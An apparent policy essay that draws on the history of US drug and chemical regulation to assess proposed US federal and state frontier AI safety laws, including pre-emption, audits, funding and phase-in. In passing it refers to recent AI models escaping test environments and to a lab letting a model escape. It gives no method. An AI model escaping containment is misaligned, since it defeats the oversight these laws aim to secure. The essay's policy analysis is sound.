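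In 1933 the Roosevelt administration proposed a replacement, and drug makers fought it. The proposal was still stuck in Congress in the fall of 1937, when the S. E. Massengill Company started selling a liquid form of the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and nobody had tested the mixture for toxicity. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Selling an untested drug was legal, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to base its seizure on the product's name. Massengill had called the mixture an "elixir," which implied that it contained alcohol, but it contained none.

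President Roosevelt signed a new law in June 1938, about eight months after the sulfanilamide deaths. It required manufacturers to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected or extended the period, to at most 180 days. Several of the AI proposals would also let a release go ahead if the agency did not respond. The original 1933 bill had not required these applications, and Congress added them because of the deaths.

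In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA gave the file to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the agency a month earlier. Kelsey found the safety evidence inadequate and told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period. Merrell resubmitted the application repeatedly for more than a year, and Kelsey kept finding gaps in it. In late 1961 doctors abroad linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA confirmed 17 cases in the United States, where Merrell had given samples to doctors for loosely supervised trials.

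The thalidomide case is good evidence that even a weak law can help. Without the 1938 law, no reviewer could have stopped Merrell from putting thalidomide on sale in 1960. But the law worked only because Kelsey was stubborn. A busier or more timid reviewer could have let the 60-day review period run out.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over prices, and his reform bill was in trouble when Kelsey's story reached the newspapers in July 1962. President Kennedy signed a version of the bill on October 10. From then on, the FDA had to approve a drug before anyone could sell it, and manufacturers had to prove that it was effective as well as safe. The problem with thalidomide was safety, so the disaster did little to justify the rule on effectiveness. Congress passed that rule because it was already in Kefauver's bill.

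For 24 years, the weaker law allowed companies to sell drugs that didn't work. The FDA later reviewed more than 3,400 products it had cleared between 1938 and 1962 and found about 1,050 of them ineffective.

### Chemicals law from 1976 to 2016

Congress took a similar approach to industrial chemicals in the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, with much worse results. A company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making a new chemical and could go ahead if the agency didn't act in that time. The company had to send any test results it already had, but it didn't have to run any tests. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that only about 15% of notices included health or safety data. The EPA could order tests only after showing that a chemical might be dangerous or that people would have substantial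 exposure to it, and the danger was hard to show without tests.

About 62,000 chemicals already in use could stay on the market without review. By 2005 the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of them and restricted only five chemicals or groups of chemicals.

Asbestos should have been an easy case because its fibers cause cancer. The EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on most products containing it and issued the rule in 1989. In 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban because the agency hadn't shown that a ban was the least burdensome way to control the risk. For the next quarter century, the EPA didn't use the same power to ban any other chemical already on the market.

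Congress finally reformed the law in June 2016. The EPA now has to reach a decision on each new chemical before production starts and review existing ones on a schedule. It no longer has to prove that its rule is the least burdensome option. In 2024 it banned the only type of asbestos that companies still imported.

### Why Congress repaired drug law sooner

| | Drugs | Chemicals |
| --- | --- | --- |
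| Start of checks before sale or production | 1938 | 1976 |
| Time before silence meant permission | 60 days, extendable to 180 | 90 days, extendable to 180 |
| Safety tests | Company had to supply them | Company supplied any it already had |
| Start of compulsory decisions by the regulator | 1962 | 2016 |
| Years in between | 24 | 40 |

The deadline rules were almost the same, so the rules on evidence better explain the difference. Kelsey could find holes in Merrell's safety data because the law required Merrell to submit it. EPA reviewers often had little more than a chemical's structure and intended use. Regulators gain expertise from running a law only if it makes companies supply information worth studying. For an AI law, this suggests that access to models and test results deserves more of a negotiator's effort than a few extra days of review.

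Disasters also played a larger part in drug law. Sulfanilamide and thalidomide injured identifiable people soon after they or their mothers took a named product. Someone who gets cancer 20 years after exposure to several chemicals usually can't say which one caused it. Sudden chemical disasters happened too, but Congress responded with other laws and didn't repair the 1976 law. The discovery of buried waste under homes at Love Canal, New York, led to a cleanup program in 1980, and the gas leak that killed thousands in Bhopal, India, led to emergency planning rules in 1986.

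Pressure from other governments helped to repair the 1976 law. The law was weak, but it left states considerable freedom to act where the EPA hadn't, and they began restricting particular chemicals. A 2006 EU law also made manufacturers supply safety data on their chemicals. US chemical makers came to prefer one credible federal system to a growing number of state rules, and their trade association backed reform.

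These histories suggest that a weak law is more likely to improve if it produces evidence and leaves other governments free to go further, though two cases can't establish a general rule. The timing is worrying, because even the faster repair took 24 years and an AI model may be out of date in six months. Waiting for a disaster is also a worse plan for AI than it was for drugs, because the first disaster could be a pandemic.

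### California's first AI law and what followed

California's legislature began with a fairly strong bill, SB 1047, which would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The bill also prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, partly because he thought it might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialized models could be equally dangerous.

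Exactly a year later, Newsom signed the weaker SB 53. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law's main requirements. Developers must publish a transparency report before releasing a frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million each. SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit or give the state power to stop a release.

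New York's experience with the RAISE Act counts against the first-step argument. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it much closer to California's SB 53, which had become a model for New York. Those changes weakened the bill by removing the prohibition and lowering the maximum fine to $3 million.

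The later steps, by contrast, moved toward stricter requirements. Illinois added independent audits in SB 315. Massachusetts may go further, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). In July its Senate passed a provision that would have independent evaluators test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The provision is part of an economic development bill, but the House version doesn't include it, and the chambers have until January 5, 2027 to agree on a text.

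On December 7, California legislators introduced several bills that would go beyond SB 53. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) endorses two of them. Mowshowitz thinks AB 1, which the Assembly's speaker co-authored, would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place." SB 27 is far more aggressive and could limit how fast companies advance their models' capabilities. *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that lawmakers also want to station independent safety auditors inside the developers.

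These bills came little more than 14 months after Newsom signed SB 53, so the first law hadn't exhausted the legislature's interest. But introducing a bill is much easier than passing one, and SB 53 can't explain all of the new interest, because Claude Mythos and the summer's escapes from test environments would have alarmed legislators anyway. Deaths drove changes in drug law, and it's a hopeful sign that these near misses seem to have had some of the same effect.

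SB 53 has also influenced federal drafting. CSIS finds that state bills, including one in Michigan, share core priorities with international rules and that Congress is drawing on them. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's implementation of the law to affect AI governance nationally and abroad.

### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a federal draft that borrowed from SB 53 and would also have displaced it. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the draft would pre-empt state laws that specifically target the development of AI models for three years after enactment. States could still regulate how people use and deploy AI, and laws of general application would still apply.

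Supporters of the draft want one national baseline in place of what American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* calls "a growing patchwork of state AI laws." They have a point about testing, because a developer sells the same model in every state and 50 different examinations of it would waste the time of scarce evaluators. But the patchwork is mostly a prediction for now, since the three enacted laws have nearly the same transparency rules.

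In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, made the most careful case for repairing the draft. Bullock argues that AI could create very serious national security problems within ten years, perhaps within two, and that only the federal government could manage the regulation this would require. Because the government can't build the necessary expertise in days or months, Bullock concludes that it should start early, even with an imperfect law.

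Bullock adds that states can't easily do the same job. In California, xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a minimal safety framework, and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. Illinois requires competent auditors who follow accepted standards, but its law lets developers choose and pay them and gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules. Bullock expects auditors there to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. Under the June draft, the Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for frameworks and write rules on auditors' conflicts of interest.

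Bullock accepts that Commerce might do little with these powers at first, since Secretary Lutnick has generally been skeptical about AI safety. The powers would remain available if a later event changed the administration's mind. The thalidomide case supports this reasoning, because the FDA needed both a reviewer and a legal basis for delay before anyone knew the drug was dangerous.

Bullock still concluded that the June draft would do more harm than good as written, because of its pre-emption clause. The clause would have pre-empted state laws "specifically regulating" AI development, a phrase that no existing pre-emption statute uses. Courts would probably judge a state law by what it does and ignore its label. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only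 the federal government could regulate. By the same reasoning, the June draft could have displaced a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps state child-safety laws for chatbots that developers can satisfy only by changing how they train a model.

Bullock worried more about losing future state laws. States can pass AI laws much more easily than Congress can, and the draft would have barred them from regulating development in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when models will be more capable and stronger laws may have more support. Bullock would accept a federal audit rule that replaced only state audit rules. This seems right, because the need to build federal capacity is a reason for Congress to fund and empower an agency, but not to stop states from protecting children.

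Industry, civil society and labor groups also opposed the draft, and the Texas Republican Chip Roy called its pre-emption a non-starter, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A commission of House Democrats thought the draft too weak. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a useful test from the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group: a federal standard should protect people at least as much as the laws it displaces. The draft's political prospects were also poor, since the Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a broader pause on state AI laws from a budget bill.

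### What seven weeks of criticism changed

The sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, seven weeks after the June draft. It fixed some of the problems and created others.

| | June draft | July FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State laws displaced | Those specifically regulating model development | Those on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting |
| End of pre-emption | After three years | No end date |
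| Money for the federal office | $100 million a year authorized for 2027–2029, plus fees | None authorized |
| Protection from retaliation | For employees who report violations of federal AI law | None |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | None clearly stated | Emergency orders |

The narrower pre-emption won over some critics. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, had been concerned about the June draft, but in a statement carried by Capitol Releases called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date. The bill would still displace the core of all three state laws.

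This history suggests that bargaining before a vote works better than relying on fixing the law afterward. Opponents of the June draft could refuse their support until the sponsors narrowed the clause. Once a law with permanent pre-emption passes, developers have what they wanted from Congress, and reformers have much less to offer them in return for changes. But holding out risks ending this Congress without a law, since neither version has passed and little time remains.

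Later proposals differ on whether federal law should override state law. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to combine a power to block models with pre-emption of state laws. Anthropic's leaked bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Stanciuc reported that the company conceded to critics that the wording was "not precise enough." The SAFE AI Act leaves states free to do more. In a statement from her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling," and Maloy, its Republican sponsor, said it left room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Maloy's support suggests that Congress may not have to override state laws to get Republican votes.

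### Pre-emption before the federal system works

A pre-emption clause can take effect the day the president signs the bill, but a testing program takes much longer to set up. Khan observes that mandatory evaluation has little force until CAISI has the staff and tools to carry it out. If a law displaced state rules before then, developers would temporarily face less oversight than they did before it passed.

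If pre-emption under the July bill began at enactment, Illinois could lose its audit rule about 18 months before developers had to retain an IVO. A wait that long would take up half the period set by the June draft's three-year clause. The July bill also lacks a clause ending pre-emption if a court strikes down the federal duties, so states could remain barred from regulating subjects that no federal rule covered.

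Congress dealt with a similar problem in the 2016 chemicals law. When the EPA formally begins to evaluate a high-priority chemical, states generally can't impose new restrictions on it. This pause ends when the agency publishes its evaluation or its deadline passes, whichever comes first, so agency delays can't block the states indefinitely.

An AI law could use the same idea with a later starting point. Federal audit rules would displace state ones only after IVOs deliver their first reports on every covered developer. State rules would take effect again if the federal office missed a reporting deadline, lost its funding or lost in court. Developers would have a reason to help set up the federal system quickly, because they would face state rules until it worked.

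### The SAFE draft's 18-month delay

The SAFE AI Act draft would allow an 18-month delay before its requirements take effect. The delay has a reasonable purpose, which is to give the government time to write standards, hire evaluators and build secure facilities. India's permission requirement, which lasted two weeks, showed what can happen when a government skips these steps. The delay would also do less damage in this bill than in the FRONTIER Act, because state laws would stay in force throughout.

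If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in mid-2027, its requirements would begin about eighteen months later, around the end of 2028. That is a long time in AI. Eighteen months before December 2026, no state had enacted a frontier AI law, and Anthropic was about ten months away from announcing Mythos.

On the earlier illustrative figures, starting with rough tests appears better than waiting. At 30 releases a year, 45 models would come out during the delay. If the first tests detected only 30% of dangerous models instead of 60%, review would prevent $30 million of expected harm per release and cost $14.8 million in fees and false alarms. That is a gain of about $15 million per release, or nearly $700 million over the delay. Review would break even if the tests detected about 15% of dangerous models. An even weaker test, or an inexperienced laboratory that let a model escape, could turn the gain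 into a loss.

Congress doesn't need one start date for everything. A law could phase in its duties according to how much preparation each one takes:

- Within 30 days, developers notify the government of covered models and report serious incidents.
- Also within 30 days, officials can issue emergency orders, based on whatever evidence they have.
- After six months, CAISI runs tests under interim standards, beginning with developers that already have agreements with it.
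- After 18 months, the full standards apply and any pre-emption can begin.

Notice and incident reports need only a small staff, and in California developers already report incidents. Emergency powers have to come early because a dangerous model could appear during the delay. Without those powers, officials would probably go back to export controls.

### When a weak law is a step forward

The most valuable condition is that the first law leave room for stronger ones. The 1976 chemicals law lacked nearly everything else a good first law needs, but the freedom it left to states helped bring about reform. If Congress insists on some pre-emption, the federal law should displace state rules only on subjects it covers at least as well, and only once the federal version is working.

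The office also can't learn anything without money. The June draft had better funding provisions than its successor. Besides the $100 million a year, it would have let CAISI charge fees to IVOs and large developers and pay technical experts more than the normal government scale. Fees would give the office some protection from a future Congress that wanted to cut its budget, though they would also make it partly dependent on the companies it oversees. The law should set the fees by formula so that the office can't lose income by annoying a developer.

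The law should also require the government to publish results. The 2005 audit found that companies claimed some information was confidential in about 95% of their notices on new chemicals, and the EPA couldn't share that information even with state officials. This made it hard for outsiders to show that the chemicals law was failing. An AI office could publish how many models it reviewed, how long each review took, what it asked developers to change and how often they agreed. The June draft would also usefully let state attorneys general receive all audit reports, which they could use to argue for stronger laws.

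Thresholds have to be adjustable in both directions, because training keeps getting cheaper. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of advanced AI, but Congress would have to approve it, according to Captain Compliance's *Congress's AI Evaluation Act*, a compliance vendor's summary. That restrains the agency, but any update could stall in Congress, where inertia kept the chemicals law unchanged for 40 years. A better compromise would let a change take effect after 60 days unless Congress voted to reject it.

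The law also needs a date on which Congress must review it, so that revision doesn't depend on a disaster. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require recommendations for permanent oversight within 360 days, according to the text at congress.wiki. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a review by MIRI, a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, welcomed this as the push Congress needs. Recommendations alone are a fairly weak push, since Congress can ignore them.

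An expiry date is harder to ignore, but it can also end a law that works. According to Captain Compliance, the Hawley-Blumenthal program would end after seven years. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks had wide support, yet it lapsed for about six weeks in late 2025 during a government shutdown. If a power to stop dangerous models lapsed like this, a developer could publish a model's weights before Congress restored that power.

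Drug law has a safer arrangement, in which the FDA's powers don't expire but some of its funding does. Since 1992 manufacturers have paid fees toward the FDA's reviews, and Congress has to renew the fees every five years. Manufacturers want them renewed because the fees pay for faster reviews, so each renewal bill has a good chance of passing. Congress has used these bills to make other changes, such as giving the FDA the power in 2007 to order safety studies and label changes for drugs already on sale.

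AI legislation should likewise put the expiry date on a provision developers want to keep, most obviously pre-emption. If pre-emption ended after three years, as in the June draft, but the power to stop a dangerous model continued, developers would have to return to Congress and negotiate over what the first law had missed.
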